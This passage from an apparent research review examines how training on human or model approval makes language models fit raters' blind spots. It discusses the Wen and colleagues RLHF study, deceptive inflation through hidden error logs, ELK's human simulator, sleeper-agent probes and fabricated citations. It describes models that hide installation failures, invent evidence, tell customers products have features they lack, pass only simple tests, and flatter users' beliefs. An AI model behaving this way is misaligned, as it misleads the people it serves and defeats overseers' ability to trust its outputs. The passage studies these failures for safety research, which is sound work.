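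o1-preview did badly mainly because it didn't ask the target questions. In its first message, it revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5. When Moore and colleagues made the model choose at each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80 percent of 20 hidden games. So it could use the target's answers once the format made asking an obvious option.

The following year, the same group tested OpenAI's newer o3 against people as well as the program. The table shows results from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), with the figure for hidden games first and the figure for revealed games second.

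| Target | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% / 22% | 6% / 65% |
| Person playing a role with assigned values | 34% / 35% | 51% / 66% |
| Person choosing by their own values | 37% / 54% | 43% / 94% |

Despite newer reasoning training, o3 failed to find out what a programmed target knew, but it was good at persuading people. In games where people played the target and o3 wasn't told what they knew or valued, it asked about their knowledge or values an average of only 0.4 times per game. It persuaded people in 51 percent of these games, though the information it gave them would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent. People volunteered information, and they may have sided with o3 when two proposals seemed equally good. When people chose by their own values instead of playing a role, o3 could also try to change what they cared about.

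The results with people are less certain than those with the program. The researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly because targets made first choices that didn't fit their own values, and o3's 94 percent comes from just 18 games. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in revealed games. The role-players rarely made worse choices than the program would have, and sometimes made better ones, so o3 usually did not win by misleading them. Still, o3 often got its targets to agree while rarely finding out what they knew, so winning someone's approval is weak evidence that a model has tracked their beliefs.

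### Where the gap comes from

Models do show a gap between reporting a mental state and using it, but it appears at different steps in these tests. In SimpleToM, models correctly reported that Mary was unaware but didn't apply this until a prompt reminded them. In Ackerman's game, the stronger models played well once they had a list of who knew what, so their trouble was in using what they worked out from the story. In MindGames, o1-preview and o3 could plan around the target's knowledge but seldom took the steps needed to find out what the target knew. Some older models in Riemer and colleagues' tests couldn't use the information well even when they had it.

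*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tries to separate these failures within one test. Its tasks include scheduling problems in which, for example, one person knows that a time slot is blocked and another doesn't. The plan that looks best to the second person is impossible given what the first one knows. The researchers score the model's grasp of events, its account of each person's evidence and beliefs, and its final plan. In some runs, they supply the correct beliefs to see whether the plan improves. They found that models sometimes inferred beliefs well but didn't produce the best plan.

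Other recent tests also find a gap between what models report about others' mental states and how they act. In *EnactToM* (2026), which tests agents that act in an environment, several models did much better at answering direct questions about mental states than at completing the tasks. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) covers 16 models that process images and text, with 200 trials each. Instructing them to reason about others to a given depth didn't reliably change how they coordinated with a partner. Most failed to send coherent nonverbal signals, and their partners often failed to act on the signals they received.

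Written reasoning most narrows the gap between reporting what others know and acting on it when the story contains everything the model needs, as in Ackerman's game. It helped less in SimpleToM, where GPT-5 got 60 percent of the judgment questions wrong even with reasoning. In MindGames, o3 reasoned but still failed to ask the right questions. A model writing a program usually can't ask its rater anything.

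## How little must a model know about its raters to fit their blind spots?

A model's outputs can come to fit its raters' blind spots even if the model knows nothing about the raters. Suppose 50 percent of the programs a model writes are correct, 30 percent have a visible flaw, such as crashing on every input, and 20 percent have a hidden flaw, such as a leap-year error. Raters approve 90 percent of the correct programs, 20 percent of those with visible flaws and 85 percent of those with hidden flaws.

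A simple form of training multiplies the share of each kind of program by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 percent. In the first round, correct programs get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, those with visible flaws get 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and those with hidden flaws get 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. The total is 0.68, so the new share of correct programs is 0.45/0.68, or 66 percent. The table also covers a harder task, on which 5 percent of the model's programs are correct at the start.

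| | Correct | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, at the start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 68% |
| After one round | 66% | 9% | 25% | 83% |
| After five rounds | 77% | 0% | 23% | 89% |
| Harder task, at the start | 5% | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| After one round | 9% | 22% | 69% | 71% |
| After five rounds | 14% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

On the easier task, training cuts the share of wrong programs from 50 to 23 percent. But nearly all the remaining wrong programs have hidden flaws, so the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong programs they approve, rises from 46 to 85 percent. On the harder task, approval rises by 36 points but the share of correct programs rises by only 9, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model had learned to do the task.

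This calculation uses only three approval rates and no information about what raters check or think. This is blind selection, in which training strengthens whatever raters approve and the model has no representation of the raters.

Hidden flaws spread even though raters slightly prefer correct programs, because at first most of the other programs have visible flaws. Once those are gone, correct programs slowly replace the ones with hidden flaws. The ratio of correct programs to programs with hidden flaws grows by about 6 percent a round (0.9/0.85), so on the harder task correct programs would need 37 rounds to become as common. If raters approved both kinds equally often, correct programs would never catch up.

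### The general rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong, but their mathematics applies to any trait an output can have. They assume that training raises the score r as far as it can while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution is then

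new p(y) = old p(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability of output y, β sets how hard the training pushes, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's outputs. If the score is the logarithm of the approval rate, β = 5 gives the same result as five rounds of the example. The share of outputs with a given trait changes by

Cov(trait, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to have higher weights. For hidden flaws in the first round, the covariance is 0.17 − 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.034. Dividing by 0.68 gives 0.05, which is the rise from 20 to 25 percent.

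A flaw spreads whenever its average weight is higher than the average for all other outputs, even if correct outputs have a higher average. The change in its share is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the flaw's original share, so selection can't strengthen a mistake the model never makes. Real training can depart from this because it adjusts parameters that many outputs share, but the formula shows why a hidden flaw usually has to start as an ordinary error.

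Optimizing harder for the score can also turn a decline in flawed answers into an increase. Suppose every correct answer scores 2, while 99 percent of flawed answers score 0 and 1 percent score 5, perhaps because they are unusually convincing. At β = 1, the average weight is 7.4 for correct answers and 2.5 for flawed ones, so flawed answers become less common. At β = 2, the averages are 55 and 221, so flawed answers become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that the same reversal can happen when developers skip this training and instead have the model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

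### Different outputs for different raters

Blind selection finds whatever does well with raters on average. A model could win more approval by tailoring its outputs to raters who would approve different things. Suppose half the raters are testers, who try a few dates, and half are readers, who look through the code. The model can write a correct but plain program, or one with the leap-year error and an attractive calendar display.

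| Program | Testers approve | Readers approve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Faulty and attractive | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Whichever each rater prefers | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The best single program wins 75 percent approval, and choosing separately for each rater wins 85. If A(y, r) is the chance that rater r approves output y, this difference is

gain from tailoring = E_r[max_y A(y, r)] − max_y E_r[A(y, r)]

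where E_r is the average over raters and max_y picks the best output. The gain can't be negative, and it is zero when one output is best for every rater. If all the raters were testers, for example, the faulty program would be best for everyone and tailoring would add nothing. A mixed group can also end up with the faulty program. If more than five in seven raters are testers, it has the highest average approval, so blind selection gives it to the readers too.

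A model can't gain approval by tailoring its answers to raters unless its input contains information about them. If a tester and a reader send identical requests, the model can treat them differently only by chance, and a random mix of programs can't beat the best single one on average. If the wording of a request instead identifies the type of rater with 80 percent accuracy, a model that follows this cue gets 78 percent approval. If the cue is less than 71 percent accurate, the model gets more approval by ignoring it.

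The model doesn't need to know why the cue works. If testers tend to begin with "quick question", selection can strengthen the faulty program after those words and the correct one elsewhere. This link is at most a very thin model of the raters, since it couldn't help predict anything else about them. In the mathematics of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, the cue is the prompt. A user who writes "I believe climate change is a hoax" reveals which answers they might approve, and if the raters behind the reward model favored agreement, training strengthens agreement in such prompts. In their experiments, the gap in scores between agreeing with the user and correcting them predicted which way the model's behavior shifted. Marcus Williams and colleagues have used simulated users to test whether training can make a model treat different users differently.

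### Five cases

What a model needs depends on whose blind spot it is and where it comes from.

| The blind spot | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All raters share it | Nothing about raters | No rater tries a leap year, so the leap-year error survives. |
| One type of rater has it | A cue to the type | Requests that mention a beginners' course get the faulty program, and others get the correct one. |
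| This rater can't check something | Her access: what she has seen or can check | She says she will compare the program with her 2025 and 2026 calendars. It goes wrong in 2028. |
| This rater has a false belief | The content of the belief | She thinks every fourth year is a leap year. The program wrongly gives 1900 a leap day, as she expects. |
| This rater could come to have a false belief | A plan for changing what she thinks | The model adds ten sample results, all from ordinary years, so that she will stop testing. |

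These requirements apply to situations that the model hasn't met in training. If a situation comes up thousands of times in training, the model can rely on a cue instead of a richer ability. For instance, when a user states a false belief, its content is already in the prompt and the model can simply repeat it. A derived belief is harder, because the rater never mentions 1900 and the model must infer from something else that she has the rule wrong.

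The output in the last case could also arise without a plan. Raters may approve programs with sample results more often, so the habit of adding them could spread through blind selection, and the samples would mostly come from ordinary years because most years are ordinary. The program and its samples would look the same as if the model had planned them, so a single output can't show which of the five cases produced it.

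### How far a record of access goes

In the third case the model has to track one person's situation but perhaps not her beliefs. Apperly and Butterfill examine this possibility for people and animals in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009). They start from the puzzle that infants seem to pass some false-belief tests years before children pass the standard one. In a 2005 experiment, 15-month-olds watched an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while her view was blocked. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, as if they had expected her to try the green one.

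Apperly and Butterfill propose that people have an efficient but limited system from infancy and develop a flexible, more effortful one later. They compare this with how people handle numbers. Infants can track about three objects exactly and tell 8 dots from 16 long before they learn to count, and adults keep these abilities alongside arithmetic.

To show how the efficient system could work, they define two relations without mentioning anyone's thoughts. A person *encounters* an object at a place when it is within a certain region around them and nothing hides it. A person *registers* an object at a place if they encountered it there and have not since encountered it somewhere else. The system predicts that people will look for an object where they register it. Maxi registers the chocolate in the first cupboard wherever it is now, so this rule passes the classic false-belief task.

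The rule fails in other cases, which Apperly and Butterfill call its signature limits. Registration connects a person to an object and a place or a simple property. It can't capture a belief that something is absent, such as "there is no red ball in the cupboard". It probably can't capture combinations of properties either, so it could track large melons and yellow melons but not large yellow ones. It also leaves out how a person understands what they see, and a person's registrations don't combine with their other beliefs to produce new beliefs.

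A record that the rater saw correct results for three pairs of dates is a kind of registration. A model could use it to predict that she hasn't seen the error, which is enough for the rater with two calendars. It doesn't help with the rater who thinks 1900 was a leap year. That belief didn't come from anything she saw in the exchange, and it combines with what she sees to make a correct result look wrong to her.

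Prakash and colleagues found a mechanism in language models that stores who did what and who could see whom, which is close to a record of access. It might support the third case but not the fourth.

Some researchers credit the infants with a real understanding of false belief, while others suggest that they follow a rule such as "people look for objects where they last saw them". *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, a later introduction to the account by Low, Apperly and colleagues, still holds that an efficient system with a minimal model of the mind explains the findings. Whoever is right about infants, the distinction is useful for thinking about raters, because it separates blind spots a model could find by recording what a rater saw from those that require working out what she thinks.

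### The rater's belief in the mathematics

A theory of how training exploits raters may have to include their beliefs even if the model does not. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze RLHF when the rater sees only part of what an AI assistant does. The assistant moves through a sequence of states s, and the rater sees only observations O(s), such as a log file. Each sequence has a true return G(s), the total of how good its states are by the rater's own standards. The rater has a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that could lie behind the observations o. She estimates the return as the average over those possibilities:

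G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater compares outputs with the usual preference formula, using her estimates of the returns, G_obs, in place of the true returns, G. They prove that an ordinary reward model learns G_obs, apart from a constant, when it is fitted to unlimited comparisons as if she had seen everything. Training then favors the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs, which they call J_obs. The rater would want the policy with the highest average G, which they call J.

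In one of their examples, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the card. If that installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added a command that discards error messages. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely.

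| What happens after the drivers install | What the log shows | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | Drivers succeeded, CUDA failed | −4 | −4 |
| The assistant stops | Drivers succeeded | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers succeeded | −5 | −2 |

If CUDA installs half the time, trying the install with normal logging has a true average return of 3.5, and the rater estimates it correctly. Hiding errors lowers the true average to 3 but raises her estimate to 4.5, so training favors hiding. This happens because a failure she can see lowers her estimate more than a silent log that only makes her uneasy. With these numbers, normal logging gets the higher estimate only if she is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure.

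Making her more suspicious can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten and she is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1, but she would rate that log at −4.4. Training therefore favors trying CUDA with errors visible, for an average return of −2.5. The assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail, and the only benefit is that the log shows it isn't hiding anything.

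Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to another policy, when it increases both J_obs and the average amount by which the rater overestimates the return. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy reduces the average amount by which she underestimates the return but also lowers the true return. They prove that if the states fully determine the observations, a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J must show at least one of these relative to a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs.

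The proof uses only the identity that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that training favors has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Either its overestimate must be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification.

The belief B in this theorem is the rater's. It affects training only through her verdicts, so the policy doesn't need to represent it. If an assistant tried both commands at random during training, silent failures would score better than visible ones, and it could learn to hide errors without representing that anyone reads the log. The theorem is therefore a more detailed version of blind selection, with the approval rates worked out from what the rater can see and what she concludes.

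Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so an assistant can deceive without meaning to. Keller and Eisenmann's standard would not count this as deception, because it requires the other person's false belief to be a step in the deceiver's plan.

The theorem concerns the best possible policy after unlimited feedback, so it doesn't show how close ordinary training comes to that policy. It also assumes one rater with fixed values, so it doesn't cover tailoring answers to different raters. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, among others, as evidence that the problem occurs in practice when raters are short of time.

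They also tried putting the rater's belief into the training algorithm, so that the reward model allows for what she couldn't see. In four test settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, the change produced the right policy in three. It failed in the case in the table, because the log of a successful CUDA install looks the same whether or not the assistant turned off error messages, so her verdicts can't show that she values the two differently. Here a model of the rater's belief helps prevent exploitation, because the developers use it to correct the reward.

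A rater could in theory correct for hidden failures herself. If she knew exactly how often the assistant hides them and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average and J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Predicting the rater or reporting the truth

The opposite extreme from blind selection is a model that works out what people will believe in every case. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call such a system a human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they can tell from the video what happened.

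At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts into words where the predictor represents the diamond as being. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe. They give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a fake picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

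Raters' mistakes favor the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, a perfect simulator matches every label, while a perfect translator disagrees with 20. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming that the labels contain no errors, so both reporters fit the data equally well. The outcome then depends on which reporter is easier to learn, and they consider several arguments that it might be the translator, the honest one.

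One argument is that predicting the rater could become simpler than reporting the truth as the predictor's model of the world gets larger and less like ours. To answer even one question, the simulator needs a full model of how people reason, whereas the translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size, while those definitions get longer. For example, if the predictor represents a room as a pattern of physical fields, the translator may need a very long definition of "person" to count the people in it.

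The translator has a better chance on computing time, because it can reuse the predictor's work on what happened, while the simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. This advantage disappears if the human reasoning needed in training is easy, because the simulator's computing time then stays fixed while the translator may have to look up an enormous number of values. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a well-chosen set of hard cases would make the translator reliably faster, and they regard this as a promising direction.

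A related idea is to penalize reporters that use the end of the predictor's computation. The theft comes before the video of the empty room, so a translator could answer early, while a simulator would have to wait for the video. But sometimes people's belief is settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point it is still uncertain whether the diamond will disappear, but already certain that people will think it is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict their belief would answer faster than one that waits until the diamond's fate is settled.

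Christiano and colleagues also consider checking a reporter's answers against one another. An honest reporter should give similar answers about two nearly identical break-ins, even if only one is obvious on camera. The check could catch a simulator that reports only the obvious one. A simulator could also learn to keep its answers consistent, though that might take more computation than telling the truth.

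Better labels help only up to a point. The person who tampers with the vault knows what they did, so they could label the case correctly. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks every possibility a human could think of would still match the labels. It would fail only on tampering that no person could understand, which nobody can label.

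These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case and count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible system that defeats it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

How much today's language models must know about ordinary raters to fit their blind spots depends largely on how regular the raters' mistakes are. If every rater misses the leap-year error, a model can match their verdicts with a single exception to the truth, and simulating the raters would add little. Simulation becomes worthwhile when the mistakes vary with what each rater has seen and believes, because a list of exceptions would then be very long. Tailoring answers to each rater can also bring large gains in those conditions, as long as the input contains enough information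 about the rater.

A human simulator should contain a description of how people reason, which might make it detectable. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include proposals for detecting one, such as training a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal activity. A positive result would be harder to interpret in a language model. Language models learn to predict what people will say from ordinary text, so they probably contain some description of human reasoning even if they don't use it to choose what to show a rater.

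## Does training on approval fit outputs to raters' blind spots?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on proxies for human approval, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

In the first task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading test, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. In the second task, the model wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students with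 Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every APPS test.

The model was not trained on the evaluators' verdicts. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier study and the other to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests, defined as the two that the model's programs had passed most often at the start. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

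| | Questions, earlier verdicts | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Evaluators' false positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reprints the result. The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same problems.

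The evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right, as a control, correctness rose and the false positive rate rose much less than before. So the errors became harder to catch because of the flawed reward signals, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

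Before training, the model already made up evidence on the reading task, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. Some of its arguments also began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments defended one answer throughout, and the made-up evidence looked more authoritative. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had invented to support it.

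### Did the programs anticipate the evaluators?

The programming result looks most like deliberate exploitation. Evaluators wrote their tests after training, yet the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of them. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test. In one case, an evaluator was fully confident in a program that passed four of his tests but only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests. Wen and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to predict what people would test.

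Blind selection on simple tests would produce the same pattern, because a program that handles two small inputs correctly will usually handle a third. Suppose 80 percent of a model's wrong programs are badly broken and pass each simple test 10 percent of the time. The other 20 percent fail only on large or unusual inputs and pass each simple test 95 percent of the time. If test results are independent within each group, about 16 percent of the wrong programs will pass four simple tests. If one round of selection first keeps only the programs that pass two other simple tests, 78 percent of the remaining wrong programs will pass all four.

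Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how programs do on the tests that evaluators tend to write and on equally simple tests that they seldom think of. Programs that did better on the first kind would be fitted to the evaluators and not just to simple inputs. Wen and colleagues didn't make this comparison. The model also could have learned little about evaluators from the training signal, beyond the fact that easy cases count. But it might have learned how people test programs from the code in its initial training data, so the result doesn't rule out that it was predicting the evaluators' tests.

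The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. But the training signal came only from running the programs, so it could not have rewarded hard-to-read code directly, and this was probably a side effect of something else in the training. The programs also had fewer lines that might read past the end of a list, an error that evaluators often looked for first. Simple tests could explain this, because such lines can crash on small inputs.

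Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked more directly at where such programs come from by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the roughly three tests that come with each problem, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests. On problems whose original tests were known to miss errors, 46 percent of the programs that passed those tests failed the extra ones, compared with 2 percent on the other problems. About half of all these failures were real mistakes, and the rest had causes such as faulty extra tests.

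Wrong programs made up about 15 percent of all rewarded programs from the start of training to the end. Zhang also sampled programs from three models that had not had this training. Among their programs that passed the weak tests, 9 of the 11 most persistent errors appeared at least as often as they did after training. The copy trained on weak tests finished only 0.2 points behind the other copy on new problems, so the weak tests did little harm to general ability.

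This doesn't contradict the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues found, because Zhang measured the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are approved. On the easier task in the previous section, blind selection lowers the first share and raises the second. Zhang's models were small and the runs were short, so the study is weak evidence about what models might learn from longer training.

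Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the misleading programs. Researchers had earlier tried a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored a flawed program above a sound one 99.3 percent of the time. But even an improved version did little better than chance on the model trained with the two simplest tests.

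If the errors survived because nobody caught them, the model may have no sign of deceptive intent for a deception probe to find. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets the result more cautiously, as a probe built for one kind of deception failing to transfer to another. That failure doesn't show that the model has no internal signal of its errors.

### The missing story

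Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). When they reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They found two faults in the code. It cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. For about 86 to 88 percent of the examples, GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to determine the right answer. The code also gave the reward models only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, with no part of the story. The model usually had to guess, and the reward model could judge only how convincing the guess sounded.

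Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52 to about 50. So when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, the same kind of training made the model more accurate.

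A further run complicates Chandna and colleagues' account. They kept the new model and the other changes but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, so by their definition it had disappeared even though the stories were still missing. The missing story therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original decline, which must also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. Their summary makes the stronger claim that the reward hacking came entirely from the missing information.

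Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than that of Wen and colleagues, which requires only that approval rise more than correctness does. A model that stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing would meet the broader definition. Only human evaluators could show whether this happened in the rerun, and Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any.

They acknowledge this and other limitations. They retrained the model in only one of the three settings, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They think the token limit may have pushed the model toward dense code, which would explain some of the obscurity, but they didn't test this by training. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading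 people, and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because human raters are also short of time and information. They added that popular training software often truncates long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. This is a reasonable defense of studying raters who can't check everything. But the paper doesn't mention the missing story, and even a hurried evaluator could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

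Given the critique, the reading experiment is poor evidence about training in which the model and its rater can both consult the text. It still shows that a model trained to satisfy a rater who can't see the facts can become better at convincing people who can look up some of those facts.

### When the right answer is out of reach

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar pattern with a model as the rater. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school math problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the ones it accepted. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by not letting the model reason before answering. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

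If a is the model's accuracy, the gap between approval and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × false positive rate − a × share of right answers rejected

The false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A model that is usually right makes few errors for a rater to approve. The table compares this limit with the gaps that Zhou measured.

| Model and task | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
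|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, math without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8 billion parameters, math without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4 billion parameters, math with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The new errors also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training. A Gemma model accepted 76 percent of the wrong answers written before training and 92 percent of those written after. A Llama model's acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 percent. Wen and colleagues got a similar result with evaluators who hadn't supplied the training signal, which suggests that errors that look right to one rater often look right to others.

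Selection can favor such errors even without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then picked the program that the same model judged best. The gap between the judge's approval and the real pass rate grew from 20 points with one candidate to 59 with 16, while the real pass rate hardly changed.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much, and it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first and compare, it accepted 1.2 percent. This works only if the rater can solve the problem. In the programming experiment, the smallest judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution, because its solution was usually wrong.

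In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a case between these extremes. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, using verdicts from a weaker model that could solve about two thirds of them itself. Accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The model could at first win approval by solving more problems, but later it gained more from wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

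Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose to about 75 percent and held up through much more training. Training on the true answers reached 77 percent. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Before the researchers limited the length of its arguments, it won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favored long arguments.

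More careful raters may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on the verdicts of judges that didn't reason first showed severe reward hacking, while models trained with judges that did reason first also received better ratings from a much larger model. But those ratings were the only measure of quality, and Zhou's results show that different models can share a blind spot.

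### When the rater can't see the facts

In the reading experiment, neither the model nor its rater had what it needed to find the right answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead studied a shopping assistant that could see a full table of product features while the customer saw little more than the prices. Another language model played the customer and rated the conversation. When it did so right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer asked for, though neither did.

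Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customer the likely outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, and both satisfaction and real value rose. The assistant knew the facts in both versions, so the difference came from what the rater could see. In the study's tests with people, participants also made better purchases and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on these later ratings.

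*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, shows how the first kind of training changed the assistant's claims. It varied what an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. The table gives the share of answers that said the product had it.

| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
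|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature isn't specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the trained model still knew which products had the feature, but its claims no longer followed that knowledge closely. Blind selection could explain this, because saying yes satisfies any customer who can't check. The model could also have learned when a false yes is safe, but this experiment can't show whether it did, because the customers were always equally uninformed.

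Developers can also reward persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned their reward only by changing a simulated listener's beliefs, whether or not their arguments were true. With a stubborn listener, an 8-billion-parameter model went from about one made-up claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

Made-up citations are a likely everyday case of outputs fitting raters' blind spots, because a rater who doesn't look up a reference can't tell a real one from a false one. Naboulsi tested 12 open models, some before and some after post-training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent before post-training and 56.7 percent after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models. Naboulsi also built a simple preference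 model that used only surface features of the citations. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But the study didn't vary the reward during training, so it can't show that training on approval caused the fabrication. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite something.

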